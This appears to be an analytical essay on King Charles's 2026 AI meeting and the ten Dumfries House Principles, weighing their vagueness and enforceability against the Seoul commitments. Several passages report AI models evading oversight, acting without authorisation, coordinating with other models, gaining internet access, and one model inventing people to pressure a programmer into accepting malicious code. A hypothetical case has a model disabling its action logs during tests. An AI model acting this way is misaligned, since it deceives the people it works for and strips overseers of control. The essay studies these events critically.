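In the most quoted line of the opening speech on 17 September, the King said that AI's development, both "its substance and its pace", was "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He said that the dangers of AI in the wrong hands needed urgent attention, and asked, "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" BNN Bloomberg's *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026), which cites a transcript, leaves out "then", but the reports otherwise agree.

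This is hard to reconcile with the official's promise, because calling something deeply concerning expresses a view, and a question that begins with "surely" implies that the answer is yes. Perhaps the official meant only that the King wouldn't recommend policies. Or the Palace may have decided after the week of 8 September that a speech that didn't mention the warnings would look strange. The King did say that AI's creators were "now increasingly warning" about it, which fits that week, although Hinton and others had been saying similar things since 2023.

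But he followed the convention more closely than the promise. In the reported parts of the speech, he did not support Amodei's plan, criticise Huang or ask any company to slow down. According to Chan, he named no countries or companies. He attributed several of his strongest points to other people, as when he told the executives that people who care about humanity's moral side were "anxiously seeking your reassurance that we will not lose control of our destiny". He asked the guests to think about how to build "international cooperation and consensus" on safety, which was close to what Haigh had said two days before.

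The exception is the word "pace", which ministers had avoided and which people following the subject associated with Amodei by 17 September. The King said only that the pace concerned him, and he balanced this with the word "intriguing", but he still went a little further than his government had. By convention, ministers would expect to know beforehand what the monarch will say on a subject like this, and Narayan was at the meeting, so the King's remark is unlikely to have surprised them.

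Many headlines mentioned "existential dangers", as in CNA's *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026). The King used the phrase differently from most people in the September debate. He was warning about misuse, with AI "falling into the wrong hands" and being used in potentially catastrophic ways. Coxon feared AI that nobody controls, a danger that does not depend on who has it.

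Other parts of the speech come closer to Coxon's fear. The King spoke of AI developing "darker capacities", perhaps even the capacity "to take life", and of losing control of our destiny. He seems to have conflated the two dangers, as Burnham would in November. That is acceptable in a short speech to a mixed audience, but the guests had to be clearer, because the remedies conflict in places. Keeping models in a few trusted hands makes misuse less likely, but it also means fewer outsiders can examine them for signs that they are getting out of control.

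### Harmony with nature

The King said the executives' task was to keep AI "firmly in the service of humanity, community and the natural world", whereas almost everyone else in the September debate would have mentioned only humanity.

The King has believed for decades that people are part of nature, and that modern societies go wrong when they treat nature as a machine to exploit. He calls this idea harmony, the title of a book he published in 2010. He applied it to AI by name at the Palace in December, when he said that people should consider innovation "within the wider systems upon which we all depend", according to The New Indian Express' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). In September, the idea appeared mostly in that phrase, in the Palace's talk of people and planet flourishing, and in the choice of the Sustainable Markets Initiative as an organiser.

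This idea has a clear practical application to data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water. A company can make its models perfectly obedient without reducing either. The idea is less useful for deciding whether to slow AI, the question that divided the guests. It could support slowing down, because in nature the speed of a change often matters as much as its size. A forest may adapt to a few degrees of warming over several thousand years but die if the same warming takes a century. Schools, courts and labour markets may be similar. But the King isn't reported to have made this argument, which would have brought him very close to taking a side.

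### Huang's answer

Huang spoke after the King and argued against a coordinated slowdown. He said each company should develop its technology safely and test it properly before releasing it. If a product isn't safe enough, he said, "we should hold it back and keep engineering", adding, "We've always done that".

This is a better argument than Huang's advice two days earlier to run as fast as you can, and the two are compatible if the danger comes only when a product reaches the public. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes delays that car without asking every other carmaker to slow down, and a rule slowing them all would delay the safe cars too. Huang's approach also avoids the hardest parts of Amodei's. Companies can start immediately, without anyone having to inspect a rival's data centre, change competition law or persuade China.

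Holding a model back from customers may not prevent harm, because the company may still be running it on its own computers. The summer's worst incidents, including those at Hugging Face and PyPI, began during testing. The day before the meeting, OpenAI had reported six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, including acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models and evading oversight. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, as Amodei feared, the most dangerous stage could be over before any product is ready for release.

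Huang's approach also relies on companies caring enough about damage to other people. They usually do, because they expect to pay for it, but a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth £100 billion would earn £2 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs other people £500 billion. The expected damage is £5 billion, so waiting would be better overall. But the company can lose at most £100 billion, so its own expected loss is only £1 billion, and it makes money on average by going ahead. The bigger the possible accident, the less a company's self-interest protects everyone else. Huang is right that a company has good reason to fix ordinary faults itself, when it can afford to pay for the harm.

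"We've always done that" is also a claim about past conduct, and Michael Wooldridge's complaint about rushed releases contradicts it. Nvidia itself mostly sells chips, and a faulty chip is a much more familiar problem than a misbehaving model.

### Hassabis and the time left

Hassabis told the meeting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was a few years away (Stan, 2026, *We will not lose control of our destiny*). Huang, who also attended, had declared around the start of the month that AGI had already arrived, while calling for 400,000 more of the chips his company sells.

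Much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI, since they were looking at the same models. But the definition affects what people think should happen next. If AGI is already here and life is going on much as before, the warnings look overdone and there is little reason to change course. If it is a few years off, there is a little time left to prepare. The King's plea for means of control "before it is all too late" makes more sense on Hassabis's view.

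Hassabis already had a proposal for how to use that time. In July he had called for a global organisation, based in the United States, to set standards for AI. This falls between Huang's position and Amodei's. Outsiders would decide what counts as safe enough, but a company that easily met their standards could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

Basing the organisation in America makes sense because most frontier companies are there, and Washington is more likely to tolerate a body on its own soil than one run by the United Nations. However, China would be less likely to accept rulings from a body based in America. The Next Web pointed out that the idea had no obvious institution to host it, since the United States had been asking the G20 not to create new mechanisms for governing AI. A private meeting with no votes and no joint statement was a good place to find out who might support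 the idea.

Stan reported that the guests made no commitments. For ministers, the day was also part of their effort to keep early access to new models. The guests continued to discuss principles in private for another 11 weeks, with Ditchley in charge.

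## The ten Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation published the ten principles on Friday 4 December, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark it. Each principle is a single sentence followed by "practical implications". The principles are voluntary and create no law, penalty or inspector. Ditchley said the aim was to set out values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to "prescribe a regulatory system".

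### How Ditchley produced the text

Ditchley says the principles "evolved" through confidential discussions that it facilitated. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) credits Ditchley with a larger role, developing the text in talks with the participants. Neither account identifies who wrote the drafts or had the final say, so outsiders can't tell which participants asked for particular wording or removed others' proposals.

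At the reception, the King said that the drafting had involved robust debate and some disagreement, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). When people who disagree have to settle on a text, they often choose words that each of them can interpret in their own way. In September, Jensen Huang had argued against a coordinated slowdown in front of the King, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for one. A sentence for or against slowing down would probably have lost the support of one company or the other, whereas both can accept that prudence is common sense.

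Ditchley said it had left some questions aside, including AI's "ultimate form" and how people will see themselves once they are no longer the only source of advanced intelligence. That seems sensible, because a company can decide whether a model is safe to release without knowing what AI will become. Ditchley didn't list the pace of development among the questions it left aside, but none of the ten headings answers it either.

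The King's own interests are easier to trace. D'Cruz, writing for Dumfries House, says the principles recognise the importance of drawing on "the wisdom of the natural world" and on knowledge that communities and cultures already have. This emphasis is very close to the King's idea of harmony, and a group of AI executives seems unlikely to have included it unprompted.

### The reception at Buckingham Palace

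Ditchley said the guests included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies, as well as from government, universities, charities and philanthropy. Andy Burnham attended, four days after presenting his own four principles to MPs. The photograph accompanying *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (McElroy, 2026) shows Burnham with the King and Demis Hassabis. George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor who now runs OpenAI's work with national governments, spoke for the company.

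The King said that responsible development had become an "even more acute" issue since September, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). He described the future as "ours to shape" and warned that there was "little time to lose". He also said that the text was not the final word on such a fast-moving subject and never could be. If so, the text will need revising, but Ditchley's announcement gives no date for a new version. None of the ten headings contains a deadline either, despite the King's urgency.

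As in September, reporters described the danger in two ways. McElroy's headline used the term "misuse", while the Associated Press headline in The New Indian Express used "existential risks". Neither term appears in the principles' headings.

Osborne went further than the text, saying it was up to developers to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress" and to keep people in charge of AI. Taken literally, this means developers should slow down whenever safety research falls behind, which the directors of the AI Security Institute had just warned might happen. It fits what Altman had been saying since September. But Osborne assigned this responsibility to everyone who builds AI, and he did not say what OpenAI would do differently.

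Hassabis argued that companies should build AI to help people with science and other kinds of progress. He did not want them to make something conscious, or something that acts entirely by itself and answers to nobody. Ditchley had just said that the principles could not settle what form AI should ultimately take, so Hassabis was speaking for himself. He thought the principles began to address questions that technologists should not answer alone.

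### Whether the companies signed anything

News reports disagree about what the companies did. Thesis9 calls them "signatories" and says they "put their names to" the principles. Faisal (2026) uses the headline *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, but adds that the text has no list of signatories. The Straits Times, citing Reuters, describes the guidelines as "developed with" the companies.

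Ditchley's wording is the most cautious. It described the reception as a gathering of those who "contributed to the development of the Principles", including "participants from" the six companies it named. Contributing could mean anything from writing a paragraph to making one comment in a meeting. The contributors were also individuals, and if the Ditchley Rule covered the autumn talks, they took part in a personal capacity and could not have committed their employers to anything.

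OpenAI is the only company whose endorsement appears in Ditchley's announcement. Osborne said "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles", which is weaker than adopting them. British ministers regularly welcome reports and then reject their recommendations.

According to the documents, people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to develop the text. OpenAI publicly welcomed it, and Hassabis spoke well of it. No published document shows that any company signed it or promised to follow it. All six companies may well agree with it, since any of them could have objected in public or stayed away from the Palace. But their silence is weak evidence of agreement, because the principles carry no penalties and a company that disagreed would lose nothing by keeping quiet.

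At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to a set of safety commitments, and the British government published a list of the signatories. The companies promised to define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Those commitments were voluntary too, but critics can say which companies made them and what they promised.

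*The Times* nicknamed the principles the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. The nickname makes the principles sound stronger than they are. Nobody has the job of checking whether an AI company follows them, whereas Magna Carta let a committee of 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke his word.

### Progress, prudence and service

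Thesis9 prints all ten headings, none of which has a company, developer or government as its subject. In five, the subject is AI itself. Software cannot take on an obligation, so readers have to work out who is supposed to act. Only two headings use the word "must". The others are phrased as recommendations or statements of fact.

The first heading states that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", which is a claim and not a commitment that anyone could break. It makes the text harder to endorse for people who want AI development to stop, and it implies that delaying AI would hold back progress. Executives were probably glad to see it at the top after three months of reading that their products might kill everyone.

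The second principle, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", comes closest to September's argument about slowing AI. It applies to the few companies that build the most capable models. Prudence presumably means taking more care as the possible harm grows, but that could require anything from another week of testing to abandoning a training run. Huang, who told the King that a company should hold back an unsafe product, can therefore say that he has always been prudent, and Amodei can cite the same principle in support of a speed limit.

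A vaguely worded rule can work if someone has the job of interpreting it. British law defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and the police prosecute people for it every day. Magistrates hear the evidence and decide what a careful driver would have done, and over the years their decisions show everyone else roughly what counts as careless. Nobody has that role for AI companies under the Dumfries House Principles, so an outsider could recognise only a flagrant breach, such as releasing a new frontier model without testing it at all. A company that didn't copy Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones would not clearly have broken the principle.

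Risks that each seem prudent can also add up to an imprudent risk across the industry. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each run a 2% risk per year of causing a disaster, and each considers this prudent. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10% a year, and about 40% over five years. Each company could honestly say it had followed the principle while the public faced a risk that few would call prudent. This is a good reason for common standards, which Amodei wanted and which no company can set alone.

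The third heading, that AI "must serve human beings and the environment", is firmer and could apply to anyone who builds or uses AI. But almost every product serves some human beings, and the heading gives no guidance when the needs of people and the environment conflict. For example, a data centre that runs cancer research and takes water from a dry river helps people but harms the environment. Outsiders can at least measure electricity and water use if companies publish the figures, though they would still have to decide how much is too much.

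### Power and accountability

The fourth principle is that power "carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". The heading doesn't specify whose power. It could be that of the companies that build frontier models, a government that uses AI to watch its citizens, or one person who controls a very capable system. This is the only heading that seems to address Altman's fear that AI would let one person, company or country dominate everyone else.

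Accountability normally requires someone to explain their actions to somebody who can check the explanation and impose a consequence if it isn't good enough. The heading leaves out the checking and the consequence, because it doesn't specify who should do the checking. Companies already answer to their shareholders, their customers and the courts, but shareholders may gain from the risks that worry everybody else, and courts usually get involved only after the damage.

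Outsiders could tell if a powerful company refused to explain itself at all, but a partial explanation is harder to judge. Liam Byrne said, for example, that Anthropic had redacted the evaluator's evidence. Readers of a redacted document cannot know whether the company is protecting its security or its reputation. The principle would be much more useful if it gave a third party the right to see the unredacted version.

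The drafting has a similar weakness. The principles include a sentence against unaccountable power, but they came out of confidential talks that an unelected King and a private charity held with some of the world's most valuable companies. This is not a serious breach of the principle, because the talks gave nobody any new power. But the participants could have published the earlier drafts, or a note on where they disagreed.

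The fifth principle, that human accountability "must hold where stakes are ultimate", leads to the most precise demand in the text. Thesis9, citing *Politico*, reports that when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions, for instance in medicine, education, security or the justice system, the people affected should be able to appeal to a human. This demand falls mainly on the hospitals, courts, schools and government departments that make such decisions, and only indirectly on the companies that sell them software.

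Outsiders can check whether an organisation follows this principle. If a hospital's software refuses a patient an operation and nobody will hear an appeal, the patient knows the hospital has broken it. The principle also goes further than British data-protection law in one way. The law already lets people contest most significant decisions that a computer made without meaningful human involvement, but that right doesn't apply if an official genuinely considers the computer's recommendation before approving it. The principle covers any consequential decision in which AI is "involved", which would include a decision approved in this way.

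A right of appeal can still mean little if reviewers have too little time. An official who hears 200 appeals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably agree with the computer in nearly all of them. Publishing how often appeals succeed would be one way to let outsiders detect this. If reviewers almost never overturn a decision, either the software is very accurate or they aren't examining the cases properly.

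Appeals also come too late for some decisions, since a person killed by an autonomous weapon cannot appeal. For such weapons, human accountability would have to mean that somebody approves an attack beforehand, or at least that a named commander answers for it afterwards.

Accountability also differs from control, which was the subject of Burnham's first principle. Ministers can be accountable for a prison riot they could not have stopped. A company could satisfy the Dumfries House wording by naming an executive to take the blame if a self-improving system escapes. That would give the executive a strong reason to be careful, but it would not help anyone regain control of the system.

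The sixth heading extends the principles to "the physical world as well as the digital". It adds no requirement of its own, so nobody can break it separately. It is presumably meant to stop makers of robots or self-driving cars from arguing that the principles only cover chatbots. It matters to Amazon, which uses robots in its warehouses, and to Nvidia, which sells chips for them. It also seems to cover drones and other weapons, although it doesn't mention them. Physical mistakes are often harder to undo than a chatbot's bad answer, which a user can ignore.

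### Safe, honest and transparent by design

The seventh principle is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". "By design" means that developers should build in these qualities from the start, rather than add a filter to a finished product that lacks them.

Honesty is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers can give a model a task, watch what it does and then ask it what it did. Claude Mythos 5 would have failed such a test badly during the AI Security Institute's exercise, when it invented several people to press a programmer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic didn't design it to do that. Developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test it to find out what it has learned. So they can aim for an honest model but can't guarantee one.

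This makes the principle either too strict or too weak. If it requires developers to ensure that a model is safe and honest, every developer of a frontier model is probably breaking it, since the institute's directors had told Burnham that there was no reliable proof current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. If it requires them only to try, no outsider could show that a company had broken it without seeing how hard its staff had tried. The principle doesn't state the sensible middle reading, which is that developers should use the best methods available and not release a model that fails.

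Transparency could mean that a chatbot tells people it is a machine, that a company publishes its test results, or that researchers can understand how a model reaches its answers. The public can easily check whether a chatbot identifies itself. Test results are harder to check, because a company can publish only the flattering ones. No developer can yet fully explain how its models reach their answers. Some models write out their reasoning, which can inform but also mislead, as when one of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's excuses.

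Openness can also reduce safety. For example, publishing every weakness in a model's safeguards would help criminals. The usual solution is to show such details to a trusted outsider who keeps them confidential, but the heading doesn't mention this.

Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said that putting them into practice would require engineers to be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. Engineers would also have to test, verify and monitor systems as those systems change, and be ready to intervene when something goes wrong. An auditor could then ask a company who is responsible for a model today, when somebody last tested it, and how long it would take to switch it off. But this is Lazar's own view of good practice, and nobody has to follow it.

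The practical implications also state that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. Outside researchers could check this without a company's help by opening an account as a 13-year-old, talking to a chatbot for a week and seeing whether it uses guilt or flattery to keep the conversation going. People will disagree about borderline cases, but a chatbot that begs a lonely child not to log off would be an obvious breach.

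### Fairness, work and education

The last three principles are about who gains from AI. The eighth, that people should share its benefits and burdens "fairly", applies to everyone but makes no one in particular responsible. Governments have far more influence than companies over how the gains are shared, because they set taxes and welfare payments. People also disagree about what is fair. Some would divide the gains according to need, others according to who did the work or took the risk, and each side could accuse the other of breaking the principle.

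A town with a data centre may get noise, pylons and a few dozen permanent jobs, while most of the people who use the computers live elsewhere. Thesis9 reports that the text acknowledges growing local opposition and warns that infrastructure built without involving the community, or at the environment's expense, may not be sustainable "environmentally or politically". This prediction may be shrewd, since executives who don't care about environmental damage may still care about planning permission. It would be easy to check whether a developer consulted residents before building, but much harder to tell whether it took their views into account.

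The ninth principle is that AI "can and should" expand opportunities for fulfilling jobs that contribute to human dignity. Employers would have to do most of this, by using AI for the dull parts of a job and leaving the interesting parts to people. The heading includes no commitment to maintain the number of jobs. A bank that dismissed 1,000 clerks and hired 50 people to do fulfilling work could claim to have followed the principle. Fulfilling jobs could also become scarcer across the economy, contrary to the principle's aim, without any single company having broken it.

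The tenth principle is the same kind of statement, about education for "the young and the disadvantaged". Schools, governments and the companies that sell to them would all have a part in it. England already publishes figures on how far disadvantaged pupils fall behind their classmates, so progress is measurable. But the heading sets no target, and exam results change for many reasons. If only private schools could afford a company's tutoring software, the company would be acting against the spirit of the principle, but it could still say that its other products served poorer children.

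### How the text compares with Amodei's proposals

Amodei had asked for three things in September. None of them appears in the ten headings, or in the practical implications that Thesis9 describes.

| Amodei's proposal | Do the headings mention it? | Nearest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside each frontier company | No | "transparent by design" |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | No | "Prudence at the frontier" |
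| An understanding between democratic and authoritarian states | No | None |

The principles do not include a slowdown because the King had asked his guests for principles they could all support, and they did not all support a slowdown. Competition law also made it risky for them to discuss limits on their own output. Governments would have to negotiate any agreement between states, and Burnham hoped to do that through the G20. The closest Ditchley's announcement comes to mentioning one is a promise by its director, James Arroyo, that the charity will keep supporting "international efforts" to develop AI that serves humanity.

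The omission of evaluators from the headings is more surprising, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in September to give them access, and Burnham had included independent checking in his own principles earlier that week. A sentence saying that outside experts should be able to examine frontier models would not have slowed anyone down much, and it would have given someone the job of applying the words "safe", "honest" and "unaccountable". Other companies may have objected, or the drafters may have thought it too detailed for a statement of values. The talks were confidential, so it is impossible to say which.

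The principles give reasons to act rather than steps like those in Amodei's plan, so a defender could say they were never meant to compete with it. Someone who accepts that prudence is common sense and that power should not be unaccountable has two reasons to support evaluators, but Huang can accept both principles and still support none of the plan's steps.

### A model that evades oversight

The principles leave much for the company to decide, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and plans to release it next month. Before then, its engineers want to use the model to help build its successor. They run 200 tests to see whether it will switch off the software that records its actions, and it does so in three of them (1.5%).

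The principles favour holding back a model that hides what it is doing and trying to fix it, which is roughly what Huang told the King that companies always do. Such a model isn't honest or transparent, so the company shouldn't release it as it is, and prudence also supports waiting. If the stakes count as ultimate, a human being should answer for the decision. The statement that AI is an engine of progress is a reason not to wait for ever, especially if the model would be useful in medicine, but it hardly justifies releasing the model next month.

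Suppose the engineers then retrain the model, repeat the 200 tests and find no evasion. The retraining may still have failed. If it had done nothing and the true rate were still 1.5%, the chance of 200 clean tests would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, the engineers would need about 3,000 clean tests. Even that rate could be too high for a model that carries out a million tasks a day, because it could mean up to 1,000 evasions daily. The retraining may also have taught the model to recognise the tests, in which case clean results show very little about how it behaves elsewhere.

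The company must now decide what failure rate is low enough, and the principles contain no number and identify nobody who could supply one. Under the Seoul commitments, it should have set a threshold before it began. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have been on site when the first three failures happened and could have published their own view of the repair. Burnham's principles would have required a quick report if the failures counted as an incident. "Transparent by design" might mean telling the AI Security Institute, telling customers when the model goes on sale, or keeping good records inside the company.

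The engineers also still want to use the model to build the next one. That could be the most dangerous choice, since a model that evades oversight might pass that tendency on to its successor or leave faults in it that nobody notices. One engineer could argue that prudence at the frontier rules this out, while a colleague with a deadline could argue that a closely watched trial on the company's own computers is prudent. The principles would not show either to be wrong.

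## Whether the King's initiative can change what AI companies do

Supporters of the Dumfries House Principles hope the King's initiative will influence AI companies indirectly, by getting rivals to talk to one another and by making it embarrassing for them to ignore a text they helped to write. They do not expect the principles to settle arguments between engineers. Critics doubt that embarrassment will matter much to companies competing for an enormous market.

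### The case for the initiative

Andrew Rogoyski, of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, thinks the King can attract these companies partly because there is "a certain sort of cachet to coming to Buckingham Palace", according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. He also thinks it helps that Britain, an early pioneer of AI that is not competing with the United States and China for the lead, has "an independence of spirit".

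Prestige explains why executives come, but it gives them little reason to behave differently afterwards. The effect of British independence is harder to judge, because all six companies that Ditchley named as contributors are American or American-owned. Nobody yet knows whether a Chinese company would accept a British invitation.

The King valued the conversation. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, quotes him praising "a remarkable willingness to listen", which he admitted might not sound particularly revolutionary. Such conversations could still be useful, because when one company's agents attack another's systems, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, both sides will respond faster if the people in charge already know each other.

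James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said the principles offer "a human-centred framework to guide choices". They could matter most inside companies. An engineer who thinks a release is reckless often has only her own judgement to support a delay. She could now also cite principles that her colleagues helped write and that her employer sent people to the Palace to launch. This benefit is plausible but almost impossible to measure, because outsiders would probably never hear of such an argument.

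Demis Hassabis told reporters he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about "the values we want to live by" (The Straits Times). Legislators can only write rules for problems they foresee, and frontier AI changes much faster than Parliament can legislate. Executives with good values may act well where no rule applies. But Britain has no frontier AI law for the initiative to supplement, and even a company with good values is under pressure to copy less careful rivals.

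Sir John Lazar, of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was "on us", meaning engineers, "to turn these principles into responsible practice". According to the Ditchley Foundation, he added that the Academy had published a guide to sustainable AI adoption that week. Professional bodies can turn a vague value into a technical standard, and customers can write that standard into their contracts. A hospital could refuse to buy diagnostic software unless the contract required the supplier to name the person accountable for it. A supplier that broke that term would be in breach of contract, even if Parliament had not acted.

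This is probably the most practical way to give the principles some force. But it works only for products with customers, and a company that uses an unreleased model for its own research has signed no such contract.

Supporters can also point to a concession in the full text of the principles, which, the Associated Press reports, require developers to address the technology's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". People from Nvidia and Amazon, as well as Anthropic, contributed to that text, so their companies would now find it a little harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

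### The protest on Prestwick beach

The first British opposition to the initiative came before it had produced anything. On Tuesday 15 September, two days before the King's meeting, campaigners wrote "AI? Eh naw" in huge letters on the sand at Prestwick in Ayrshire. Geo News' *King Charles faces bold AI backlash as giant ‘AI?* (2026) translates this as "AI? Er, no". The beach is under the flight path to Prestwick Airport, and the campaigners wanted arriving guests to see the message.

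Despite the slogan, the protesters were mainly objecting to a set of large developments proposed for Scotland, evidently data centres, rather than to AI models or the meeting. Lisa Beacham, who coordinated the protest, praised the King's reputation as an environmentalist and hoped he would tell the technology leaders how much environmental damage campaigners feared. Another protester, Roz Lauchlin, wanted a moratorium because the plans were moving "far too fast".

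Lauchlin sounds like Amodei here but was talking about construction. A moratorium in Scotland would hardly slow frontier AI, because the companies could build elsewhere. But a British government could grant this demand by itself, which is not true of a slowdown. The Scottish Government is responsible for planning and could postpone a decision about a site in Ayrshire without China's agreement.

The campaign grew during the autumn. On 14 November about 6,000 people marched through Edinburgh to demand that the Scottish Government halt decisions on large AI data centres until it had consulted communities, according to Modern Scot's *6,000 March Against AI Data Centres as Scotland Still Lacks a Definition* (2026). Friends of the Earth Scotland, which opposes the developments, put the number at over 6,000 (Stanners, 2026, *Thousands march to stop AI data centres*). Its campaigner Kim Pratt said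 the data centres would have a "huge impact both on people and nature" (STV News, *Campaigners ‘won’t stop’ until moratorium announced on AI data centres*).

Three weeks later, the published principles included a warning about building such infrastructure without involving local people. The protesters may have influenced this, but opposition to data centres had become common in several countries, and the drafters worked in private.

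### The case against

British critics of the December text mostly accept its values but complain that nothing backs them up. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles. But Thesis9 reports that he told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. He cited recent cyber-attacks and warnings that AI might soon undermine encryption. He also criticised governments for offering incentives to attract AI companies while those companies warn about their own products, a complaint that applies more to British ministers than to the King.

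The technology site KBY Technologies, writing for British users, called the principles "sensible and almost impossible to disagree with" and thought this was their weakness. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* argued that almost any product could pass as safe, honest and transparent because nobody has set a test for those qualities.

A defender can answer that campaigners and journalists will check whether companies follow the principles. Thesis9 gives the example of a company that welcomed the principles and then built a system with no way to appeal to a human. Critics could quote the company's own words against it. This works well for the few definite parts of the text, such as the right of appeal, but badly for vague ones such as prudence.

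The Dumfries House Principles have no separate body to hear complaints and publish rulings. That is a bigger problem than another of the critics' objections, that companies are helping to write the standards by which others will judge them. Britain's advertising industry writes its own code, and its knowledge helped to make the code workable, but a separate body, the Advertising Standards Authority, hears complaints from anyone and publishes its rulings. A company that loses has to withdraw the advertisement or face bad publicity and, in serious cases, referral to a regulator.

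One clear drawback of the private talks was that they hid any objections. The public would learn more about a company from its objections than from its support for human dignity.

### Whether promises restrain competitors

All these arguments depend on whether a company will keep a public promise when it could profit by breaking it. Let *G* be what the company gains by breaking the promise, *L* what it loses if people find out, and *p* the probability that they do. A purely self-interested company will keep the promise only if *pL* is greater than *G*.

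Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking a promise by releasing a model a month early is worth £100 million and that a scandal would cost £300 million. If outsiders have an 80% chance of recognising the breach, the expected loss is £240 million and the company waits. If the promise is so vague that the chance is only 10%, the expected loss is £30 million and the company goes ahead. Competition makes a breach more attractive by raising the gain, *G*, since customers who leave for a faster rival may not return. It can also lower the loss, *L*, because breaking a promise is less shameful when everybody else has broken it too.

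Executives may keep promises because they believe in them. Their conduct then depends more on their beliefs than on the promise, which offers little protection when someone else takes over.

The chemical industry provides some evidence. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care, which initially had no outside inspection and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found no sign that members were cleaning up faster, and some evidence that they were improving more slowly. Companies with poor records could join and benefit from the code's good reputation. AI is a very different business, but its companies have the same incentive to join a voluntary code without changing anything.

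### The record of Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was an agreement between governments that mostly committed them to keep working together on AI risks. They kept meeting, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but much of the consensus had gone by the Paris meeting, where Britain and the United States would not sign the joint statement.

At the same summit, leading companies separately promised to let governments test new models before release. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that, among the major developers, only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to early access. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published the results, which gave the public an assessment independent of the companies' own.

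Google had started well, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a detailed safety report, which it published only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google said it was honouring them, but told *Time* that it had given the model to the British institute only after release. The parliamentarians could make the accusation because Google's name was on a published list and the promise to be open about testing was fairly specific.

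Under the Seoul commitments, the 16 original companies and four that joined later also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR counted 12 that had done so by March, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which left eight without a framework it recognised. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time and promised a final version within three months. A small watchdog, the Midas Project, noticed when xAI missed that date. xAI published the final version in August.

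Most of the leading companies kept the promise to publish something, and outsiders could easily see which had not. The companies also made a more important promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. That promise is much harder to check because each company sets its own threshold and can change it.

Some companies did change their rules, partly because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping while others carried on would not make the world safer. That argument is reasonable, and Amodei's later call for coordinated pacing follows from it. But it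 also means that a company's voluntary limit was weakest when a rival was about to overtake it, which is when the limit would have mattered.

The best result of the Seoul commitments may have been a California law that, since January 2026, has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators found it easier to require what most of these companies were already doing. Supporters of the Dumfries House Principles can reasonably hope for a similar result, though the Seoul commitments included a specific document that Californian legislators could require.

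### What the companies did in the autumn

On 20 September, three days after the King's meeting, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. In November, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October and now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

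This was clearly prudence at the frontier, and it must have been expensive. But OpenAI attributed it to an incident, not to the King. It had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, a month before the meeting at Dumfries House.

Progress on outside evaluators was less clear. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to give evaluators access similar to that of employees. The White House then agreed voluntary commitments with major developers, and by early December its AI task force had set deadlines. LaCasse reports that companies had until 31 December to establish partnerships with outside evaluators and internal safety teams, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent committees to review compliance. No one has announced a penalty for missing these dates, but outsiders will be able to see whether a company has met them,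 which the Dumfries House headings do not allow.

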